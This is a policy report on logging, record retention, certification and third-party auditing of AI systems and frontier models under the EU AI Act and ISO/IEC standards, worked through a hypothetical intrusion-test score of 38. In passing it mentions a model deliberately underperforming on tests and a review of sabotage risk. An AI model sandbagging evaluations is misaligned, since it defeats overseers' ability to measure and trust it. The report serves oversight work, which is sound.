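| Information about serious incidents | Signatory whose model has systemic risk | 5 years from the incident or the document, whichever is later | Safety and security chapter |

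Under the rule about earlier versions, a developer that revised its model documentation after release would have to keep the original, and an auditor could compare the two. The transparency chapter also commits signatories to protect the documents against unintended alteration, but only encourages them to follow technical standards when they do.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the whole code by August 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer appeared on the Commission's first list of signatories. The Act binds all these companies if they offer their models in the EU, but the code's additional retention periods apply only to those that accepted them.

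The code's requirements for test evidence go further than those in any of the 2023 texts. Before releasing a model with systemic risk, a signatory prepares a Model Report for the AI Office. The report contains the evaluation results and explains how the signatory ran and scored each test and drew out the model's abilities. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

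Five samples can show what a test was like, but they are a poor way of finding errors. In our example, the grading model wrongly failed three of the 100 answers. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one of those three is 1 − (95 × 94 × 93) / (100 × 99 × 98), or about 14 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, the AI Office would need 63 transcripts. Under the code, signatories promise to supply a sufficiently large number of further samples if the AI Office asks.

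A developer can keep that promise only if it still has the outputs. The ten-year period covers the description of an evaluation but does not clearly extend to the transcripts. It is unclear whether a developer would have broken the code if it deleted the transcripts after a year and the AI Office asked for them in the third year. One added sentence could settle this. The code also sets no period for keeping the model's weights.

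The auditor's question about who approved the release falls under Commitment 8. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), developers must allocate responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. They must describe this allocation in their safety frameworks. Signatories of the code also commit separately to tracking their key decisions about systemic risk, so the AI Office should be able to learn who held which role and what they decided.

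### ISO/IEC 24970: from an event to a log entry

The Act's wording on high-risk systems was general, so the committees had to specify much of the detail. An early proposal, *AI system logging*, on the website of BSI, Britain's national standards body, was based on a November 2022 draft of the Act. It envisaged a common technical format with machine-readable schemas, so that logs from different systems would have the same structure. It also noted that ISO's committee on archives and records was considering a similar project, and that working together could help make logs more useful as evidence. Commission observers thought that providers might not need to transmit data in real time and could store it until it was needed, as in an aircraft's black box.

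SC 42's draft, ISO/IEC 24970, is much less prescriptive about format. CEN and CENELEC put the same text to their own members under the title *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In the draft's basic information model, a log consists of entries that each record one event, state, input, output or decision. An entry can contain a timestamp, an identifier for the component or person that produced it, an event type code, the data (the "payload") and a severity label. An annex gives an example of a fuller data structure, but it is informative, not binding, so a provider can design its own and still conform.

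The draft divides the triggers, the occurrences that cause the system to write an entry, into three groups:

- Triggers from operation include software errors, unusual inputs, possible attacks, users' requests and the outcomes of those requests.
- Triggers from automated monitoring include adversarial attacks, unwanted bias, inputs outside the system's intended domain, and model drift (a gradual change in how well a model fits the data it meets).
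- Triggers from human oversight arise when a person intervenes or carries out an audit.

The list's group on automated monitoring also has a heading for logging the development of machine learning models "for auditability purposes". This is the closest the list comes to covering records of a frontier developer's tests. The draft states elsewhere that logging can take place during design and testing, but does not require it.

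A provider doesn't have to log everything on the list, but under clause 6 it must consider risk when it decides which events to detect, which of them are relevant, and which relevant ones to log. The provider of a recruitment system might begin with the risk that the system unfairly rejects people with career gaps. It would then identify events that could reveal the problem, such as a rejection, a recruiter's decision to overrule one, or a change in rejection rates, and choose how often to record them. The draft gives the example of logging more frequently during a cyberattack. It names ISO/IEC 23894 and the European draft prEN 18228 as risk management standards that a provider could use for the analysis.

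Under this approach, a provider that overlooks a risk will probably also fail to log the events that would reveal it. SC 42 seems aware of this weakness, since it concedes in the draft's introduction that developers cannot fully know what to log until a system is running. The draft partly compensates by requiring the technical documentation to explain and justify, as applicable, the criteria for deciding which events are relevant and which to log. An auditor could therefore challenge the reasons for a missing entry, though no one could recover it. The documentation must also cover retention policies and what happens when the log's memory is full.

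Several other requirements depend on what is "appropriate" or "technically feasible". For example, a timestamp must be as accurate as its role demands. Two auditors would probably not reliably agree on whether a timestamp is accurate enough, but both could check whether the provider had written down a reason.

According to VDE, the draft requires long-term retention of logs only where a law or regulation makes it necessary. Those logs need persistent storage and secure backups. A third party may receive them only with the necessary permissions, and must guarantee to store them securely and delete them when it no longer needs them. The international draft thus leaves the retention period to the law, while the Act requires providers to choose a period that suits the purpose.

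### prEN 18229-1: logging for the AI Act

JTC 21's draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (prEN 18229-1, 2026), addresses that problem. It makes ISO/IEC 24970 a normative reference, so some or all of the international text becomes part of what a provider must meet. Smith's commentary on AI standards, *Two standards, one architecture* (2026), describes a deliberate division of labour. ISO and IEC provide the technical specification, while the European text connects it to the Act and contains the annex that maps its clauses to the legal requirements.

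The European draft defines an event as a change of state or circumstances, including an expected change that doesn't happen. In a recruitment system, a missed human review would therefore count as an event. The draft requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle, and it organises them around the purposes in Article 12.

For risk identification, the provider looks for events that help it analyse hazardous situations, in which people are exposed to a possible source of harm. An unexplained rise in rejections of older applicants might be one such event. Events that suggest a substantial modification, such as replacing the underlying model, form a separate group. For post-market monitoring, the provider needs events that show how the system performs across its customers. A deployer mostly needs to follow its own use, so it might log warnings that recruiters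 ignored. The provider must also keep reassessing which events to log, which makes sense if many risks appear only in use.

The draft then ties the strictness of the logging to the potential harm. The provider determines an appropriate level of traceability by answering questions about each hazardous situation, including whether the harm would be irreversible. If it would be, the provider must retain the logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it to its source.

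This rule is better than a fixed six months when harm takes a long time to appear. In the recruitment example, the firm would have to estimate how long a rejected applicant might take to discover that the software had treated her unfairly. If it considered a lost job irreversible and expected discovery to take two years, it would have to keep the log for at least two years. But the rule is harder to audit than a fixed period, because the provider classifies the harm and estimates the delay. A provider that regards a lost job as reversible, since the applicant can find another, may avoid the rule altogether.

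### One log entry for an agent's tool call

Suppose the recruitment system is an agent built on a frontier model. A recruiter asks it to review 200 applications, and at its fourteenth step it calls a tool that marks one as rejected. The values below are invented. The right-hand column gives the status of each field under the two drafts, the Act and VDE's summary.

| Field | Example | Required or illustration? |
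|---|---|---|
| Time | 2028-03-14T09:26:53.412Z | Required according to VDE. Clause 6 of the ISO/IEC draft only recommends a timestamp, but any timestamp must be suitably accurate |
| Component | screening-agent / tool-runner | Required according to VDE |
| User | recruiter-0417 | Required according to VDE, where privacy permits |
| Type of event | Tool call completed | Illustration. The draft lists an event code as a possible component |
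| Tool, input and result | set_status; application 48213, "rejected"; success | Required in part. The provider must log events in relation to inputs or outputs, but the draft does not fix the level of detail |
| Link to other events | Request 7f3a, step 14 | Required if the link is necessary for managing risk, relevant to the intended purpose and technically feasible |
| Severity | Notice | Illustration. VDE lists severity as required for errors, and this call succeeded |
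| Model version | Supplier's model, build 2028-02-20 | Illustration |
| Human approval | None | Illustration. The Act requires the identity of the verifier only for remote biometric identification |
| Fingerprint of the previous entry | 9c1e…a4 | Illustration. The provider must identify the requirements for protecting integrity, and can choose another method |

The labels based on VDE are less certain than the others because VDE's summary does not separate what the draft requires from what it recommends.

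Neither draft names a tool call as a trigger. The provider could log it as the outcome of a user's request, or because the ISO/IEC draft lists communication between a system and its components as a possible source of information. Whether the provider has to log this call depends on its risk assessment. A call that rejects an applicant should require logging, but one that only opens a CV might not. But if the agent misread the CV at step three, the entry for step fourteen would show only the consequence, so the link to earlier events is probably the most important field in the table for an agent. That field comes with three conditions.

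Leaving the model version out of the log would also cause trouble. CEN-CENELEC's draft defines traceability in the context of Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct how a system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that it matched the version on the market. This is difficult if the frontier developer has since updated the model and the log does not show which version was used. But the draft says this only in a note to a definition, and the note does not by itself oblige anyone to record a version number.

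### Neither logging standard is finished

SC 42 registered ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, as a new project on 15 March 2024, according to the standard's catalogue entry. Voting on the enquiry draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026. Smith wrote on 5 June 2026 that the text had reached the final-draft stage.

The text does not seem to have been published by mid-November 2026. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's page for the text, still listed it as a project on 15 November, and a European database still listed it as a final draft on 13 November. Catalogues can be out of date, so this is not quite proof. CEN-CENELEC lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version.

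The European draft is further behind. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), an entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards body, lists the draft's enquiry period as 28 May to 27 July 2026. CEN and CENELEC list its publication date as 30 May 2027. Both texts could still change, and following them now helps a provider prepare but gives it no presumption of conformity. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness about how such texts are developed.

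### EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the Act

The quality management standard has moved faster. JTC 21 sent it to enquiry in October 2025 as prEN 18286, and CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July 2026. The law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has since cited it in the Official Journal, making it the first harmonised standard under the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 14 October 2026 as the date it enters into force. A provider of a high-risk system that follows the standard is now presumed to meet Article 17, which requires a quality management system.

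JTC 21 wrote a new standard although ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the AI Office indicated in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the Act, and that standard stayed outside the harmonisation process. Buyers could easily confuse the two, because ISO/IEC 42001 has also had "EN" in its name since its European adoption in March 2026. Under ISO/IEC 42001 the organisation sets its own risk criteria, while JTC 21's standard defines quality as compliance with the Act.

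CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), an enquiry draft, requires providers to retain documented information for the period that the applicable regulations specify. It also requires documents about systems that the provider has developed and tested to remain available for at least each system's lifetime, which the provider defines. For a product used for 15 years, this could extend retention beyond the period in Article 18 of the AI Act, which ends ten years after the product reaches the market. The lifetime requirement also refers readers to subclause 4.6.4.3 for the retention of written evidence, but clause 4 of the draft ends at 4.5. The published text may well have corrected this.

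The draft also lets a provider use another standard or its own technical solution while there is no harmonised standard for logging. The provider must then document which legal requirements the harmonised standards do not cover, justify its measures and supply objective evidence that they are sufficient. A provider that used the final draft of ISO/IEC 24970 in this way would have more to prove than a competitor that waited for the citation, but it could start collecting logs earlier.

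### The Digital Omnibus moves the dates

Under the Act as first adopted, most duties for high-risk systems would have applied from 2 August 2026, before either logging standard was ready. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the proposal, the duties would have applied to Annex III systems six months after the Commission confirmed that adequate standards or other support existed, and to Annex I products 12 months after. Without that confirmation, they would have applied from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

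The Council and the Parliament kept the two final dates and dropped the link. They had broadly settled on fixed dates by March 2026 and reached a provisional agreement on 7 May, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached* (2026). The regulation, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July and entered into force on 27 July.

| Systems | Original date | Commission's proposal | Final date |
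|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III, such as recruitment software | 2 August 2026 | 6 months after confirmation, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after confirmation, by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The link would have protected companies from having to log before anyone had agreed on how to do it. It would also have made the starting date hard to predict and, until the final dates arrived, given anyone who preferred a later date a reason to welcome delay in the committees. Fixed dates remove that incentive, but providers carry the risk that the standards arrive late. If CEN and CENELEC publish prEN 18229-1 on 30 May 2027, a provider of recruitment software will have about six months to apply it, and the Commission will need part of that time to assess and cite it.

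Some systems may never have to meet the logging rules. Legal 500 notes that high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, with special provisions for those that public authorities use. A firm that releases a recruitment agent in November 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design could avoid Article 12 indefinitely. An agent built on a frontier model is perhaps less likely to stay exempt, because the firm will want to replace the model when a better one appears, and doing so might change the design significantly.

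### No request yet for standards on frontier models

All these standards are for high-risk AI systems. EN 18286 copies the Act's definition of "provider", which includes developers of general-purpose models, but its requirements concern AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry for the approved text, describes the standard as primarily for organisations that supply high-risk systems. A frontier developer that builds its own recruitment product would need these standards for the product, but it relies on the code of practice for the underlying model.

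Article 40 of the Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems and, "as applicable", for the duties of general-purpose model providers. The Commission's revised request to CEN and CENELEC explains the presumption of conformity with reference to high-risk systems and Articles 9 to 15. The Commission does not seem to have issued a request for general-purpose models by December 2026. JTC 21 could start work on standards for these models without a request, but the result could not become a harmonised standard.

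The code may be the better instrument for now, because it took less than a year to write and the AI Office can ask for information that a certifier might never see. But developers can decline to sign it, and signing brings no presumption of conformity. A developer that rejects the code has to convince the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which could include keeping test outputs for ten years or for only one.

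If the Commission asked for a standard, JTC 21 could reuse EN 18286's document-control clauses fairly easily. The logging drafts would need more work, because the choice of events to log depends on a system's intended purpose, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Many of the events that matter to our auditor also happen before release, so a committee would have to add triggers for logging them and decide how long to keep the entries.

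## 2025 to early 2026: rules for auditors, and how certification differs from a model audit

Certifiers were selling ISO/IEC 42001 certificates before anyone had finished AI-specific rules for their auditors. They worked under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for bodies that certify management systems of any kind. In July 2025, SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42006, which, according to ISO (2025), supplements that standard with requirements specific to AI.

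BSI used the occasion to warn of a "wild west" of unchecked audit providers. City AM's *British body tames AI audit frontier with world's first global standard* reports BSI's claim that hundreds of British firms were offering AI assurance, and that AI developers provided many of these services. BSI also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it gains if buyers distrust its rivals. But its worry was reasonable, because a buyer can't tell from a certificate alone how long the audit took or whether the auditors knew anything about machine learning.

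The new standard applies to certifiers that want accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 work, but a consultancy can still sell its own "AI audit" without following it. The standard helps buyers tell the two apart, because they can ask who accredited the provider and against which standard.

### What ISO/IEC 42006 adds

The *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is a checklist that certifiers fill in when they apply for accreditation from NABCB, India's accreditation board. It sets the clauses of the two standards side by side, which makes it easy to see what is new.

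The general standard lets each certifier determine what its auditors need to know, but ISO/IEC 42006 sets minimums. Auditors need an education equivalent to university level, at least four years of full-time work in information technology or data protection, and at least one year of work related to AI systems. They must also have completed 24 hours of relevant training and have recent experience of auditing management systems, either ten audit days or three audits. A team leader must have taken part in every stage of at least three audits. Few people had done three ISO/IEC 42001 audits by 2025, so information security audits count instead until 2027.

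The team as a whole must understand machine learning, software development, risk assessment and the laws that apply to AI. It must also be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed. The certifier adds criteria for the client's technical area, such as natural language processing or fraud detection. None of the competence clauses mentions tests for dangerous capabilities. A person with four years in databases and one in fraud detection could meet the experience requirement, although a sensible certifier would send a frontier developer someone who understands large language models.

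To keep certifiers impartial, ISO/IEC 17021-1 already bars them from selling management system consultancy to their clients or doing their internal audits. ISO/IEC 42006 specifies that, for ISO/IEC 42001 clients, this ban covers advice on information security, data protection and risk management systems. It also bars certifiers from doing internal audits under the name "inspections" and from outsourcing the certification work. They may teach public courses if they give only generic information. An auditor who finds that a developer has no retention schedule can report this but can't write one for the developer. Under these rules, the client still chooses and pays the certifier.

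A certifier must also carry insurance, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' annual revenue, so fairly few certifiers may be able to take on the largest developers.

The rule on access matters more for frontier models than for most AI. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the client will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The certifier then decides whether it can do an adequate audit without that material. If it can't, it must tell the client that the audit can't go ahead until the two sides agree on access. A developer can therefore keep its weights and test sets from the auditors and still obtain a certificate if the certifier judges that it doesn't need them, as it easily could for an audit of processes.

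Audit time depends mainly on headcount. The final draft of the standard, from ISO (2025), has an annex that starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle. Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, a guide from an audit firm, gives a table of auditor days that it attributes to ISO/IEC 42006:

| People working on AI | Client that produces AI systems | Client with several roles |
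|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 6.5 days |
| 26–45 | 8.5 days | 11.5 days |
| 86–125 | 12 days | 16 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 17.5 days |

Frontier developers build, sell and use AI, so they would probably belong in the right-hand column, and most have far more than 175 people working on AI. Audit days rise much more slowly than headcount, and a client with 175 people gets less than three times as many as a client with ten. The *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, which the certifier LRQA wrote for its customers, describes a first visit, usually of two days, in which the auditor meets top management, learns about the AI systems and plans the main audit. After certification, the auditors return at least once a year, and the client needs a new certificate after three years.

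### Certificates held by frontier developers

Several large developers have certificates. In November 2024, Amazon's cloud division announced one from the American certifier Schellman for Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Q Business, Amazon Textract and Amazon Transcribe. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that Schellman, which ANAB accredits, had certified its AI management system. In July 2025, Microsoft announced a certificate from Mastermind, which ANAB also accredits, for Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

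The scope of a certificate is easy to misread. Amazon Bedrock, for example, gives customers access to models from many developers, including Anthropic. A certificate for Bedrock covers how Amazon runs the service, so it provides no assurance about how Anthropic tested its models. A certificate for a chatbot product might also leave out the research team that trains the next model and tests it for dangerous capabilities, even though that team's work matters most to our auditor.

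In principle, anyone can check a certificate's status and scope, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the certifier to disclose them on request, except in special cases such as security. The developer's statement of applicability is more informative because it lists the controls the developer has adopted. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to identify the version of that statement, but a reader would normally have to ask the developer for a copy.

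The Amazon and Anthropic certificates are older than ISO/IEC 42006, so their first auditors did not have to meet its competence rules. Both certificates would come up for renewal around the end of 2027 if the certifier used the standard three-year cycle.

### What a certificate shows about one model

A certificate shows that accredited auditors visited the organisation, sampled its records and found that its processes met ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 requires the certificate to state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. Clients can't put the certifier's mark on a product or a laboratory test report. NABCB's checklist repeats a note from the general standard that a certification audit is not a legal compliance audit.

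Suppose the developer that announced a score of 38 out of 100 intrusion tasks had held a certificate since before the release. Three years later, our auditor would know that the certifier's auditors had visited each year. If they chose the intrusion test as a sample, they would have looked for a dated threshold, a test plan, a result and a manager's approval. Their notes should still exist, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certifiers to keep client records for the current certification cycle and one full cycle after it, or between three and six years. This retention rule is firmer than any that ISO/IEC 42001 imposes on the developer. The notes are confidential, but our auditor could read them with the developer's consent, and they might prove that the threshold of 50 existed before the score of 38.

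The notes would be much less likely to show that the score was right. If the model was an agent that wrote a million tokens on each task, a person would need about 50 hours to read one transcript. An audit of 17.5 auditor days is about 140 hours, so the team could not finish three of the 100 transcripts even if it did nothing else. Software could read them faster, but the certifier has no duty to use it or to grade the answers again. The three correct answers that the grading model marked wrong would almost certainly go unnoticed.

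Certifiers can fairly reply that they never claimed to certify the model and that the certificate has a different purpose. BSI argues that the new standard helps regulators, customers and investors tell credible governance from unchecked claims. Processes also change more slowly than models, so a well-run testing procedure still applies to the next model, while a test result may be out of date within months. The certificate can also form part of a scheme for certifying products under ISO/IEC 17065, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025).

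A product certification scheme needs requirements for the product, and no committee has yet agreed on what a frontier model must or must not be able to do. Until one does, a frontier developer can get a certificate only for its organisation.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different kind of check, defined as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the developers' systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts rely on deep and secure access to non-public information. Miles Brundage leads AVERI, a non-profit that promotes such audits, and his co-authors come from more than 20 other organisations. Some of these, including METR and Apollo Research, already test frontier models, so they could gain work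 if the proposal succeeds.

The main difference from certification is that a frontier auditor tries to find out whether particular statements are true, such as the statement that the model solves only 38 tasks. A certifier checks whether the developer has a procedure for testing models and follows it.

Brundage and colleagues agree with the certifiers that an audit should cover the whole organisation. They warn against "abstraction errors", in which an auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about one part of it. For example, an auditor may test the public model while the company's own engineers use a more capable one with fewer restrictions, or the company may relax a filter the week after the test. A model that is safe in a chat window may be unsafe as an agent that can call tools. The public service may be secure while the stored weights are easy to steal.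 They want auditors to examine models and systems, computing hardware and governance, because a gap in any of these can undermine a good result elsewhere.

The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much a reader can rely on an audit. Black-box access means the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs, white-box access includes the weights and other internals, and grey-box access is somewhere between.

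| Level | Time and rough cost | Access and evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents; the auditors run their own tests | No glaring problems in one system. The auditors take the company's statements largely on trust |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, decision records, interviews; the auditors repeat some of the company's tests | Can reveal sloppy work and selective reporting, if the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the auditors |
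| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, detailed logs, training data, continuous monitoring | Can reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Can reveal deliberate deception by a well-resourced company |

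Brundage and colleagues call their cost estimates very uncertain. They want every frontier developer to undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced ones to move up to AAL-2 soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible in the first half of 2026. AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not feasible when they wrote, and they thought these levels might not be feasible until 2027 even with prompt investment.

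### An assurance-level audit of the 38

An AAL-1 team working before the release would have had a few weeks to run its own intrusion tasks on the model, perhaps with the safety filters switched off, and to read some internal documents. If the model had failed those tasks too, our auditor would have independent support for the developer's claim. But the team would probably not have checked the developer's grading, and both the team and the developer could have underestimated a model that needed unusually good prompts to show its ability.

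At AAL-2 the team would have repeated a sample of the developer's own tests. If the sample included the intrusion test, the team would have rerun the 100 tasks and could have noticed that the grading model was too strict. It would also have looked for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming, checked that the model on the market was the one it had examined, and seen the records of the release decision. An AAL-2 finding would answer most of our auditor's questions. The two higher levels would mainly add confidence that the developer was not withholding a better result or running a stronger version elsewhere.

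All this assumes the audit took place at release. If the first audit team arrives three years later, the developer may have deleted the weights, and even AAL-2 requires a model to test.

An early audit also creates a record-keeping problem. To stop developers from training models on an auditor's private tests, Brundage and colleagues sensibly ask them to promise not to view, keep or train on the inputs and outputs without the auditor's consent. But this makes the auditor the only holder of that test evidence. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to record their procedures, evidence and reasoning well enough for another auditor to repeat the work, but they set no retention period. Certifiers already have a fixed one, although their records are usually much less interesting. If the auditor were a small non-profit that closed after two years, the best evidence about the model could be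 lost.

They also want a finding to expire automatically when its assumptions no longer hold, for instance after a major update. Our auditor would then see an expired finding, but it would still describe the model the developer released.

### Who would check the auditors

Accreditation bodies oversee certifiers, but frontier auditors have no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues propose two. The first is an accreditation programme for auditors, with a basic tier and additional endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. The second is a non-profit that would set standards, inspect auditors' work and withdraw credentials. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to supervise the auditors of American listed companies. A government would approve the non-profit's standards, but the non-profit could pay the private-sector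 salaries needed to hire people who understand frontier models.

They want lead auditors to hold no shares in the companies they audit, and suggest that lead auditors might sign the findings personally, since a similar rule improved financial audits. A company could publish a summary of a confidential report if the auditor attested that the summary was fair. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion. This is stricter than ISO/IEC 42006, under which a certifier that can't see enough does not start the audit.

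Brundage and colleagues identify several obstacles. There are too few qualified people, and many of the best hold shares in the companies they would audit. An auditor might turn down the riskiest models for fear of being sued for far more than its fee. Participation is voluntary, so careful companies take on a burden that careless ones avoid, although some American laws and pledges have begun to call for audits. At the highest levels, auditors need to know that nobody has hidden anything, which is hard to establish when an employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

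The most serious obstacle is probably the lack of agreed criteria. Brundage and colleagues concede that no set of criteria is both generally accepted and sufficiently detailed, and that existing regulations mostly require companies to have a policy of some kind. If an auditor measures a developer against its own policy, even a very thorough audit may show only that the company followed a weak rule. ISO/IEC 42001 has the same weakness. A detailed standard updated every few years would not fully solve this, because models change within months and companies learn to satisfy the wording. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest fixed goals and flexible methods, as in financial auditing.

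### When developers want outside review

Five months earlier, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several frontier developers, had set out its own view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes three uses for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating tests or reviewing methods and reasoning, test the same claim with their own methods, and supply expertise or staff that the developer lacks, especially in classified fields.

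The Forum considers outside assessment most valuable when a model is near or past a danger threshold, or when the developer relies on a new kind of safeguard. It advises assessors who repeat tests to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or near a threshold. It acknowledges that repeating a test often exposes errors in the original, including biased scoring. Our developer's result of 38 would be a good one to repeat, since the upper end of its confidence interval is only slightly below 50.

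It also argues for restraint, because repeating a full set of tests is expensive, few organisations can do it securely, and assessors use such different methods that their results are hard to compare. To repeat a test, an assessor needs a nearly identical version of the model and complete documentation of the original test, from the prompts to the scoring rules. The Forum admits that this is often difficult, but it would be easier if developers had to keep both.

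Much of this is compatible with AAL-1 and parts of AAL-2. The main disagreement is over who controls the assessment. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in outside assessors and how deep their work should go, based on what they expect to be most useful, and this work complements internal assessment. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something troubling.

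The developers' approach is partly circular, because the amount of outside review a model receives depends in part on how close it appears to be to the threshold, and the developer's own test determines that. If a bad prompt or a faulty grader had produced a score of 15, the developer would have seen little need to invite outside reviewers, although they would have been most useful then. The Forum is right about cost, because nobody can afford to repeat every test on every model. Having someone other than the developer choose tests at random would probably address both concerns.

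### Continuous audits and product tests

An annual visit suits a management system better than it suits a model that changes every month. ETSI, a European standards body that began in telecommunications, has published a specification, TS 104 008, for assessing AI systems continuously. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* describes the method. The provider first collects the requirements that apply to its system and turns them into measurements with thresholds. For our developer, one requirement might be that the model solves fewer than 50 of the 100 intrusion tasks. Then a cycle begins:

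1. **Trigger.** A date arrives, or something happens, such as a model update or a fall in performance. Here, the developer produces a new version.
2. **Measurement.** Automated tools run the tests. The new version solves 44 tasks.
3. **Evidence.** The tools collect the results, logs, model parameters and data samples, and link them to the requirement.
4. **Status.** Software compares 44 with 50 and records that the system conforms. The report stays on file.

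If the next version solved 52 tasks, the status would change, and a named person would be responsible for deciding what to do. The following cycle would show whether the remedy had worked. The provider can review the results itself or give outside auditors access to the reports and evidence through a secure interface. A certifier could also base a certificate on this current data.

Three years later, our auditor would have a dated series of scores for successive versions, which is better than a single announcement. But the provider manages how requirements are translated into measurements, so a weak threshold would produce a long record of conformity. A faulty grader would also repeat its mistake in every cycle, and if the developer used the same 100 tasks for years, some might end up in training data. Somebody would therefore still have to check the test from time to time, even with continuous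 auditing.

SC 42 is writing a series on the tests themselves, ISO/IEC 42119. Part 2 explains how to apply the established software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, to AI systems. Other planned parts cover red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and the quality of systems that generate text. The series should make it easier to plan tests and document them so that other testers can understand them, but it seems unlikely to specify how many completed intrusion tasks should count as too many.

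Certifiers have started to sell assessments of products. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* describes three schemes that BSI announced on 14 October 2026. The first prepares providers of high-risk biometric systems for assessment under the EU's AI Act. It is a pilot, because BSI is not yet a notified body and can't issue the official certificate. The second tests applications built on large language models for qualities such as correctness, relevance and toxicity. The third assesses how well a company manages the risks of a specific product or model, using NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 23894. DEKRA, SGS and several of the German TÜV companies offer competing services, and Biometric Update warns buyers that these are not interchangeable.

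Our developer could buy the language model test, but none of the qualities Biometric Update lists is a dangerous capability. The risk management scheme comes closer, because BSI could use it to certify the model that scored 38. BSI would assess how the developer had identified and controlled the risk of computer intrusion, but the framework lets the developer decide how much risk to tolerate.

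## 2025 to 2026: NIST drafts documentation and testing standards for ISO/IEC

NIST announced its AI Standards Zero Drafts project in March 2025. A zero draft is a near-complete draft standard that NIST prepares with outside comments and then proposes to a standards committee. NIST is working on two, one about documenting datasets and models and one about testing. If SC 42 adopts them, auditors will have more specific standards to check against than ISO/IEC 42001, which mostly lets the developer decide what documents and tests contain.

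### From a topic to a proposal

People who need AI standards had complained to NIST that the standards took too long to write and that too few kinds of experts took part. Adding experts to a committee tends to slow agreement, so NIST consults widely before the committee starts work. It chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, publishes a full draft, revises it and submits it to the committee. Anyone can comment by email without joining a national committee.

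Dunietz explains in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that NIST offered four topics and chose two. The two it did not choose were a common vocabulary for the parts of AI systems and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. None of the four was about event logs, retention periods or model weights.

The documentation draft is further along. NIST published an outline in September 2025, took comments until 17 October, and released the full text, NIST AI 300-1, in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as the first document from the pilot. Comments closed on 16 September. NIST plans to send a final version to INCITS/AI, the US committee, which may propose it to SC 42 as a new project. NIST expects to contribute heavily to the committee's work but will not maintain the text.

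### Required, recommended and optional fields

The draft has two templates, each a list of main fields that a public document about a dataset or model can contain.

| Main field | Dataset | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Optional |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Optional |
| Composition and provenance | Recommended | Not in the template |
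| Design | Not in the template | Optional |
| Training | Not in the template | Optional |
| Evaluation | Optional | Optional |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Optional |
| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The template's only required field must contain enough information for a reader to determine whether a given model is the one the document describes. This is useful, since it was our auditor's first question, but a developer could satisfy the template with a page that only identified the model.

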